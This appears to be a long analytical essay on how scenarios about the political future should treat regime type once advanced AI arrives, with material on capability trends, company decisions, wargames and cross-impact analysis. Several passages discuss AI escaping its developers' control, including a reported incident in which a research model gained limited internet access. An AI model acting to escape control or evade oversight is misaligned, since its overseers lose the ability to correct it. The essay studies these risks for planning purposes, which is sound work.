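Most dictatorships eventually run into trouble over succession, ageing leaders or supporters who lose faith. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could remove some of these causes of change, which would lock the regime in. To keep its AI workforce loyal, a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies. Leaders could also use AI to make commitments that nobody could later undo.

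But a regime that kept using exact copies of the same model for fifty years would fall behind rivals with newer ones, and each time it upgraded, it would have to make sure that the new model was just as loyal. Permanent rule is therefore more plausible if the regime has no serious rivals, for instance because its country has become much more powerful than all the others combined. The same methods could also entrench a democratic constitution, with AI systems that refused to serve anyone who cancelled an election. Later generations might still object to being bound by that constitution.

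Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming a dictator. They argue that people's loss of influence may be irreversible, because a state that can predict and stop protests also prevents people from correcting its course.

### Regime type becomes part of the story

In a scenario with advanced AI, the author can still take each country's starting regime type from the data. After that, regime type has to depend on what happens in the scenario. AI could change how much rulers need their people, which would alter the chances of a coup, a revolution or a slow loss of democracy. An author who labels China an autocracy and the United States a democracy until 2040 has assumed that none of this happens, or that its effects cancel out.

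Past rates of regime change can't show how long autocracies would last under advanced AI. Suppose that, at past rates, 80% of today's autocracies would still be autocracies in twenty years. If AI halved the yearly chance of a change, the share would be about 89%, and if AI doubled it, about 64% (ignoring countries that change and then change back). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to expect more durable autocracies, while *Algorithmic A-Legality* gives reasons to expect less durable ones.

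AI may also change how a country's openness relates to its stability. About twenty years ago the political forecaster Ian Bremmer drew a "J-curve", on which very closed and very open countries are stable and those in between are prone to instability. The Political Instability Task Force found much the same pattern in its data. Bremmer now writes in the Nepali Times that AI will first make both very closed and very open countries more fragile. Later, he writes, closed systems could become more stable than open ones if a few governments or companies control the most advanced models. He thinks widely available open-source AI could prevent this.

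The argument that advanced AI would change why regimes last or fall is still mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and historical parallels, and von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too young to provide much data. The study of Chinese police purchases, one of the few to measure a political effect of AI, covers facial recognition under a regime that was already secure. The old theories have far more evidence behind them, but all of it comes from states that needed their people, because nobody has observed one that doesn't.

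The four kinds of dependence also needn't disappear at the same time. AI can sort through citizens' messages long before it can replace an army, because replacing soldiers also requires robots, factories and fuel. For some years a government might know much more about its people while still needing them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A scenario set in those years can keep more of the usual politics than one in which machines do nearly everything.

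Regime type would still affect outcomes during this period because it affects how a country introduces AI. A legislature with real power could forbid an army that answers to one person, and a free press could reveal that someone was building one. In a closed autocracy, the ruler could order such an army without anyone's approval.

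## What do political scenarios miss when they treat AI as one technology among many?

Global Trends 2040 describes AI spreading over two decades, with governments making most of the important decisions. A scenario in which AI changes how much rulers need their people corrects part of this picture, but it can still leave out how fast AI improves, which decisions companies make about it, and the possibility that nobody controls the most capable systems.

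### Speed

Regime changes usually take years. Spain's transition took about three, from Franco's death in November 1975 to a democratic constitution in December 1978, and Hungary's slide into electoral autocracy took most of a decade.

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure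 horizons above 16 hours.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and every 197 days over a longer period that includes earlier models.

| Period | Doublings at 131 days each | Doublings at 197 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's transition (3 years) | 8 | 6 |
| One US presidential term (4 years) | 11 | 7 |
| A slow erosion like Hungary's (10 years) | 28 | 19 |
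| A 20-year scenario | 56 | 37 |

At the faster rate, the horizon would grow about 2,300-fold in one presidential term (11.15 doublings before rounding). A 16-hour horizon would become 18 years of full-time work, or a little over one year at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a legislature that took three years to pass an AI law would be regulating systems with horizons more than 300 times as long as when it began.

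Fifty-six doublings over 20 years would give a task longer than the age of the universe. At the faster rate, the horizon would pass a 40-year career in about four and a half years, so either growth will slow or the measure will stop being meaningful long before a 20-year scenario ends. The measure is already under strain. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

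The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models covered most of that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so future doublings may take longer than 131 days.

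The best counterargument comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

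A gap of that size equals about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by less than two years. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. Those four months are a short period, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But AI affects politics through real work, so scenario authors should give these figures more weight than the benchmarks.

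Governments can also act faster than regimes change. In March 2020 dozens of them closed schools and borders within weeks, but by then people had started dying. If a government waits for an equally visible AI disaster, AI systems may have changed again by the time it acts.

### Could the pace itself increase?

AI now does part of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a team that spent 11 weeks studying the company, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

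Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If better methods alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or roughly four to nine times.
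3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If better AI keeps adding research labour, the pace could keep rising, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that runaway progress would follow. Experiments need chips, and a shortage could slow progress even if research labour became almost free. A scenario author therefore has to decide how much computing power each country has before deciding how fast its AI improves.

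### Decisions that companies make

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's new rules. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

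In a National Intelligence Council scenario, a government would probably have made a decision like this. In this case, a company halted work on a strategic technology and set the conditions for continuing. The episode lasted eleven days, and few legislatures could have held a hearing in that time.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with weaknesses that both had found in cryptography, a problem that used to belong to intelligence agencies. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

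Companies also control much of what outsiders know. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but kept the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe most of them in general terms, but a government relying on the published report would still have to take the main conclusion largely on trust.

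States might be able to take these powers back. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might also use the Act to control the supply of computing power, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

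The reply is right that the state has the greater power in the end. Companies with no army can't refuse a determined state for long, and OpenAI and Anthropic did report their findings to the government. But a state has to notice a problem before it can intervene, and by then the company may have made the decision that matters. A scenario needs a point at which the government takes over, or a reason it never does. Regime type affects the timing, because an American president might have to win a court case that a Chinese leader would never face.

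### If nobody controls the winner's AI

In Renaissance of Democracies, democracies' lead in AI is good news, which assumes that they control what they build. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to stop autocracies from dominating the world with AI, but also warns that powerful, uncontrolled AI would be dangerous wherever it was built. If developers lose control of an AI system, there is no reason to expect it to abide by the constitution of the country where it was trained.

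A made-up example shows how looking only at who builds AI first can mislead. Suppose that if democracies develop AI carefully, they have a 60% chance of being first, and the leading AI has a 5% chance of escaping control, whoever builds it. If they race, their chance of being first rises to 80%, but the chance of escape rises to 20%.

| | Careful development | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies are first | 60% | 80% |
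| Democracies are first and control their AI | 57% | 64% |
| The leading AI escapes control | 5% | 20% |

Racing raises the chance of a democratic victory that anyone would want by only seven percentage points, and it quadruples the chance of a disaster for everyone. An author who records only the winner's regime sees a 20-point gain for democracy instead. Whether the race is worth it depends on how bad an autocratic victory would be compared with a loss of control, which can't be determined from the winner's regime type.

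Regime type may still affect how likely a loss of control is. Engineers usually see the warning signs first, and they need to be able to report them without ruining their careers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that would let technical staff dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. The law would also protect people who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. These protections are more useful where courts are independent and newspapers can publish what a whistleblower tells them.

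Regime type could also affect whether rivals can verify that each is keeping to an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors can learn more in a country where employees, journalists and opposition politicians may contradict the government. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests building controls into AI chips. This would depend less on a country's openness, although the government would still have to let inspectors examine the chips.

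This is a strong reply, but democracies keep secrets too. The US government built the atomic bomb without telling the public or most of Congress, and a centralised AI project might be almost as secret. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence in a country with a free press. An autocrat convinced of the danger could also order a halt without winning a vote. Open institutions probably help people discover and report a problem, but they are less of an advantage if the leaders who hear about it would rather keep racing.

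### What players do in simulated AI races

Nobody can observe a real race to advanced AI from beginning to end, so researchers have asked people to act one out. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, some of which it can keep secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

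*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Spying and theft were common. Players sometimes negotiated last-minute agreements, but these often broke down before the game ended.

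Several teams often developed the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then had to pass its own safety roll, and the game ended badly if any team failed. If two teams each had an 80% chance of success, both would succeed only 64% of the time. A balance of power protects countries from each other's ambitions, but it can also give AI more chances to escape.

Regime type mattered in the games, though hardly in the way Renaissance of Democracies would suggest. Elections disrupted American strategy, while the players representing China were generally more consistent in reducing risks. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", especially under such an agreement. Anthropic's *2028*, by contrast, argues that democracies must stay ahead.

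These results show what certain players did under certain rules, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits. Three of the four authors helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. The team had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups interested in AI, and all five conference games took place at events of the Effective Altruism community, where concern about AI risk is widespread. Almost half the games were in Britain and none is listed as taking place in China, so the players' consistent portrayal of the Chinese government largely reflects Western ideas about it.

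The finding that governments fell behind is partly built into the rules, because the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The military attacks are more informative, since players could choose almost any policy. But players know that the game will end within hours and that nobody will die, which probably makes them more reckless than real leaders. The games are useful for finding conflicts that a scenario author has overlooked, but not for estimating how often those conflicts would lead to war.

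### An illustration: Separate Silos with automated AI research

We can see what difference advanced AI makes by adding it to Separate Silos, the Global Trends scenario in which the world breaks up into closed blocs. Suppose, as an illustration with invented dates, that an American company automates AI research in 2030 and a Chinese company does the same six months later. The European, Russian and Indian blocs have no such AI. Trade barriers go up in the early 2030s, as in the original scenario.

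| Claim in the original | Reason in the original | With automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation withers | Countries can't attract foreign talent or collaborate | Reverses in the two leading blocs, holds elsewhere |
| The blocs become economically viable | New technology makes up for some of the lost trade | Undetermined |
| Large militaries avoid direct war | They concentrate on internal security | Undetermined |
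| States mix democratic and authoritarian rule | They want to keep order at home | Holds at first, then undetermined |

**Innovation.** In ODNI's *Separate Silos*, wealthy countries start to make up for lost talent by spending more on education. The American and Chinese blocs now have less reason to do this, because they can run more copies of their AI and need foreign researchers less. Their progress is uneven, since software can improve within weeks, while new drugs and materials still need laboratories and trials. The other three blocs still lose foreign talent and can't replace it unless they steal the models.

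**Viable blocs.** Automated research could help a bloc find substitutes for goods it used to import. But AI depends on one of the most international supply chains. ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, is Dutch, and in this scenario the European Union leads its own bloc. The Americans would have to keep trading with Europe, copy the machines or manage with the chips they had. Europe could demand access to American AI in return. The five blocs might survive, or the smaller ones might have to join one of the leaders.

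**War.** The military argument loses much of its support. A six-month lead matters more when AI improves faster. Measured roughly by METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days, a six-month lead makes the leader's horizon 2.6 times as long as its rival's. If both sides improve twice as fast, the same lead makes it about seven times as long. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to use force before its rival deploys the most advanced AI, as the losing side in Intelligence Rising often did. Broken trade ties also give it less to lose. Nuclear weapons still make such an attack extremely dangerous, and the scenario doesn't establish whether governments would fear retaliation more than falling behind.

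The original claim about mixed government works for the first few years, while governments still need soldiers, workers and taxpayers. After that, leaders could drop the democratic part, unless a parliament had already limited their control over the machines. Both outcomes fit the same trade barriers and technology, so the author has to specify who commands the automated police and who can replace those commanders.

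In this version, an AI could also escape its developers, a possibility that Separate Silos leaves out. Closed networks might slow its spread, but they would also make it harder for blocs to warn each other. A government that discovered a dangerous failure in its own AI might hide it from rivals, who could then make the same mistake.

Other parts of the scenario still hold or get worse. Developing countries still lose their export markets, and automation could remove the cheap-labour advantage that might have helped them recover. States without a bloc are still on their own, and large countries with plenty of resources still adapt best, because data centres need land and energy.

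The date matters a great deal. If AI research were automated in 2038, the original could stand almost unchanged until its last two years.

### What the older scenarios still do well

Demography is the most reliable part of the older scenarios. Everyone who will be 15 or older at the end of 2040 has already been born, so migration and early deaths are the main uncertainties in projecting the size of each country's workforce. A shortage of young workers may matter less if AI can do their jobs, but elderly voters will still want pensions and care.

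Alliances also change slowly and influence who gets AI. A country's allies may sell it chips or let it use their data centres. A small state with no advanced AI of its own would have even more reason to seek a protector than the threatened states in Separate Silos. The Council's account of why threatened states join blocs would therefore remain useful.

For authors who write about AI, the most useful part of the older scenarios is their description of public discontent. The Council describes economic stagnation driving people back to ethnic and religious identities, and voters pressing governments to turn migrants away. Advanced AI would arrive in these societies, and their anger would affect whom people elected and, as long as governments still needed soldiers, whether soldiers obeyed orders. In Intelligence Rising, AI decided American presidential elections in only a few games, near the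 end, and no team played the voters.

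## How can an AI scenario set represent regime type?

The simplest AI scenario set leaves regime type out. A second design adds it as one variable, running from democracy to autocracy. The design that takes the most work splits regime type into the parts that matter for AI, such as the roles of voters, courts and soldiers, and varies each separately. The best choice depends on the decision readers have to make.

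### Three designs

A scenario set can leave out regime type when it informs decisions that would be the same under any government. For example, a power company planning for new data centres until 2030 needs to know how fast AI firms will build them, which hardly depends on whether the next election is fair. Most AI scenario sets come close to leaving regime type out, but they still make political assumptions. The leak in *AI 2027*, for example, depends on a press that is free to report it.

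A single axis suits decisions that concern many countries and depend on regime type itself, such as how a development agency should divide its support for elections. Scenario writers can take each country's starting value from V-Dem and look up how often similar regimes have changed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a grid by a researcher named Han, who sorts ways of governing AI by whether the process is democratic and whether its decisions are binding. The second question is useful because a democratic body that can only give advice has no power to restrain anyone.

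But the axis gives the same value to two countries with fair elections even if one has a court that could stop the president from misusing AI and the other has nobody who could. It also works badly for stories that run far into the period of advanced AI, because by then regime type depends on what happens in the story.

The third design replaces the label with separate questions. Four seem especially important for AI:

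- limits on the executive: whether courts and the legislature can stop a head of government from using AI against opponents
- control of the largest computing clusters: whether one person or body decides what runs on them, or several do
- independent oversight of labs: whether inspectors who answer to neither the lab nor the head of government can examine a model, publish what they find and halt its use
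- rules of succession: who gains the power to instruct the AI when a president, party leader or chief executive dies or leaves

Features of a regime can vary independently. A country might have strong courts but no inspectors, or several rival labs that all obey the same ruler. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on accountability, institutional limits and who holds authority in practice.

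This design suits decisions about the institutions themselves. A legislature deciding who may command a public AI project, or a lab's board deciding who may change a model's instructions, learns little from a scenario that describes the country only as a democracy. But four parts with two values each give 16 combinations, and adding fast or gradual AI progress makes 32, so the scenario author needs a way to discard those that make no sense.

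### Cross-impact balance analysis

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed such a method in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Cross-impact balance analysis is for systems that experts understand only in words, where nobody has the data for an ordinary simulation. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* lists energy, climate and sustainability as its typical subjects. As Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains, it works as follows:

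1. List the factors and give each a few possible values.
2. Score how far each value of one factor favours or hinders each value of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). The scores from one value to all the values of another factor should add up to zero, since whatever favours one outcome makes its alternatives less likely.
3. Choose a combination, with one value for each factor. For every possible value of a factor, add up the scores it receives from the values chosen for the other factors.
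4. Keep the combination if, for every factor, the chosen value has the highest total or ties for it.

Weimer-Jehle calls such a combination consistent. Its parts support one another, so nothing within it pushes any factor towards a different value.

This example describes one country that leads in AI by three factors: whether limits on its executive are strong or weak, whether control of its frontier AI is spread among several bodies or concentrated in one, and whether AI progress is gradual or fast. The scores below, invented for illustration, show how the value in each row affects the values in the columns.

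| | Limits: strong | Limits: weak | Control: spread | Control: concentrated | Pace: gradual | Pace: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits: strong** | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Limits: weak** | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Control: spread** | +2 | −2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Control: concentrated** | −2 | +2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Pace: gradual** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| **Pace: fast** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

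Each score needs a reason. In this example, strong limits favour spread control because courts can stop a president from seizing the labs. Weak limits favour fast progress because a ruler can push through data centres and power plants without a vote. Spread control also favours fast progress because rival labs race each other. Fast progress favours concentration because the leading lab pulls further ahead of its rivals.

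The first combination to check has strong limits, spread control and fast progress.

| Factor | Total for the chosen value | Total for the alternative | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Strong: +2 − 1 = +1 | Weak: −2 + 1 = −1 | Yes |
| Control | Spread: +2 − 1 = +1 | Concentrated: −2 + 1 = −1 | Yes |
| Pace | Fast: −1 + 2 = +1 | Gradual: +1 − 2 = −1 | Yes |

The three values are consistent with one another. The second combination has strong limits, concentrated control and gradual progress, as in a single public laboratory supervised by courts and parliament.

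| Factor | Total for the chosen value | Total for the alternative | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Strong: −2 + 1 = −1 | Weak: +2 − 1 = +1 | No |
| Control | Concentrated: −2 − 1 = −3 | Spread: +2 + 1 = +3 | No |
| Pace | Gradual: +1 + 1 = +2 | Fast: −1 − 1 = −2 | Yes |

This combination fails. Concentrated control weakens the limits on the executive, while those limits push control apart.

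Of the other six combinations, only the one with weak limits, concentrated control and fast progress is consistent. Progress is therefore fast in both consistent futures, although their politics are opposite. A scenario set with the pace of progress as its only axis would have merged them into one story.

The result is fragile. Suppose the author decides that fast progress favours concentration by 3 points instead of 1, and lowers the matching score for spread control to −3. The future with strong limits is then no longer consistent, leaving only the one with weak limits.

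Analysts can also see where an inconsistent combination leads by replacing a losing value with the one that beat it, checking again, and repeating until nothing changes. If they change only the worst-fitting factor each time, three of the eight combinations lead to the future with strong limits and five to the one with weak limits (counting the two futures themselves). If they change all the losing values at once, only two lead to each future, and the other four end up in an endless loop. These counts are not probabilities, because they depend on which rule analysts choose. Weimer-Jehle points out that the choice of rule never affects which combinations are consistent.

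### Regime type in a model of the whole world

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has used the method on a much larger scale. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes a model with 11 factors. One is "polity type", whose five values run from strong democracy to "nonocracy", where states have largely broken down. Another is the rollout of information technology, which can be limited, managed or unmanaged. AI has no factor of its own. The team made 1,832 judgements about how the factors' values would affect one another in 2040, and only 11 of about 4.05 million combinations were consistent.

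*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) lists all 11 attractors for the previous version of the model. Eight have illiberal democracy, and only one, the "Hope attractor", has strong democracy. It also has well-managed technology, low violence and an economy that grows under government guidance.

In the 2025 version, 11,118 combinations led to this future. Nearly five times as many, 51,733, did in the 2026 version, because of changes the team made to the model. The team had changed its rule for following inconsistent combinations. It must also have changed some scores, because the total score of the hopeful combination rose from 81 to 85, which a new rule alone can't cause.

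Consistency shows only that a future fits the judgements in the table. The 2025 paper is rightly cautious, saying that modellers' decisions will always be somewhat arbitrary, but Homer-Dixon writes that the model "is telling us that the Hope Attractor is real".

The model also can't represent a democracy and an autocracy competing to build advanced AI, because it gives the whole world one polity type. A scenario author would need separate political factors for at least the United States and China.

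### Two planning studies from 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The predicted arrival of artificial general intelligence had moved earlier across these methods, but none has a track record of predicting it. The report advises governments to use the forecasts to structure scenarios and prepare for several futures, instead of planning around one date.

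They trace the disagreement among experts to three questions:

- Will today's methods be enough for artificial general intelligence?
- How quickly would it spread through the economy?
- How fast would it improve after reaching human level?

All three are technical or economic. The review's table of indicators covers reasoning, automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in computing and capabilities that matter for security. It has no entry for who controls the AI or whether anyone can overrule them. A government using the table could notice that AI research had become automated but miss that one official had gained control of it.

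The review also shows how much the definition of a factor matters. In one large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A scenario that gives a date for "advanced AI" without defining it could therefore be decades away from what a reader has in mind.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (August 2026) start from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, such as cutting off a dangerous model, and don't estimate how likely each crisis is. They cover four classes of threat: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary the answers to three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For concentration of power, the questions are whether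 someone intends the outcome, whether they are authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

The group then rated how useful each government capability would be in each scenario. The number of capabilities essential to a response varied as much within a class of threat as between classes. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the three questions are more useful for planning than the name of the threat. The same may be true of regime labels, since two scenarios about democracies could call for very different preparations.

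This is a pilot result. The group rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and doesn't claim the ratings are representative. Whether a scenario counts as "authorised" also depends on regime type. In a country with strong courts, a president who uses AI against the opposition breaks the law. In a closed autocracy, the ruler may have written the law that permits it, so the same scenario could be authorised there and just as dangerous.

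### Does more detail make a scenario set better?

More factors require more invented judgements. The worked example needed 24 scores, but five factors with two values each need 80, and 15 factors with three values each need 1,890. No evidence exists for many of these scores; for example, nobody has observed how the automation of AI research affects a supreme court.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) reduced the effort by having a language model play five experts and fill in a table of 15 factors about Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts debated and gave a confidence level for each score. A program then varied the scores at random, changing the less certain ones more, and counted how often each combination stayed consistent. This is a good test of fragility, and human panels could use it too. But one model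 played all five experts, so their agreement adds little evidence, and judgements about unprecedented events are still guesses even if they take less effort to produce.

Adding up the scores can also create false precision. Weimer-Jehle's scale measures how strong an effect is, whereas Homer-Dixon's measures how confident the team is that the effect exists. On Homer-Dixon's scale, a small effect that everyone believes in outweighs a very large one that people doubt. This is a serious problem for AI, where some of the most important effects are both very large and very uncertain.

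Discarding inconsistent combinations can remove important scenarios. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities because a cautious risk estimate may be too high but should never be too low. In the worked example, the combination of strong limits, concentrated control and fast progress is inconsistent. Yet it describes a democracy in which one body has just gained control of the leading AI, and courts and legislators might still be able to act. An author who deletes it leaves out the moment when a decision would matter most. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) offers a version that uses probabilities, although someone still has to supply them.

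Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the method, like a two-axis grid, gives only end states. Ross and Ross add that consistent scores don't guarantee a coherent story, and that their model can't represent sudden breaks in how a system works. If AI changes faster than institutions can adjust, a country may never settle into a stable combination.

A minister can remember four stories but won't read a table of 1,800 numbers. Homer-Dixon replies that people without special training can follow the arithmetic, and that once the team has published the scores, anyone will be able to change them and run the model again. This is an advantage over a model built on differential equations, but few readers will have the time. Authors could publish a handful of stories along with the few scores that, if changed, would add or remove a story. In the worked example, one of those scores is the effect of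 fast progress on control.

These objections are good reasons to use few factors. They support the single axis less than they seem to, because an author who writes "democracy" has made the same judgements about courts, labs and succession without writing them down.

### Indicators and conditional forecasts

An author can reduce the guesswork by choosing factors that people can observe.

| Part of regime type | What to watch |
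|---|---|
| Limits on the executive | V-Dem's yearly ratings of legislative and judicial constraints, and whether the government obeys court rulings about AI |
| Control of the largest clusters | The share of a country's AI chips under one owner or ministry |
| Independent oversight of labs | Whether inspectors can publish without the lab's approval, and whether they have ever halted a model |
| Rules of succession | Whether a law or company charter names who takes command of the AI, and whether a handover has followed it |

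Some indicators change slowly and others within days. V-Dem's ratings for a year appear the following spring, and by then a lab may have released several new models, so scenario authors also need to track court rulings and company announcements.

Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They also warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. A trigger is more likely to work if a named person must then review the plan by a certain date.

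Conditional forecasts can test the links between factors. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how outcomes would change under different decisions, and to compete on questions that someone can settle within six to 24 months. An author could ask for two probabilities:

- If the US government takes control of a frontier lab during 2027, will V-Dem's rating of legislative constraints for that year be below 0.5?
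- If it doesn't, will the rating be below 0.5?

If forecasters answer 50% and 35%, the 15-point gap suggests that concentrated control and weak limits go together. This gives the author a better basis for a score than intuition.

A president who already ignores Congress may be more likely to seize a lab, so the gap doesn't prove that the takeover itself would weaken Congress. Asking the same questions about a takeover that Congress had approved would help to separate the two explanations. If the answers are nearly the same under every condition, the author can drop that link, and perhaps a whole factor, from the set.
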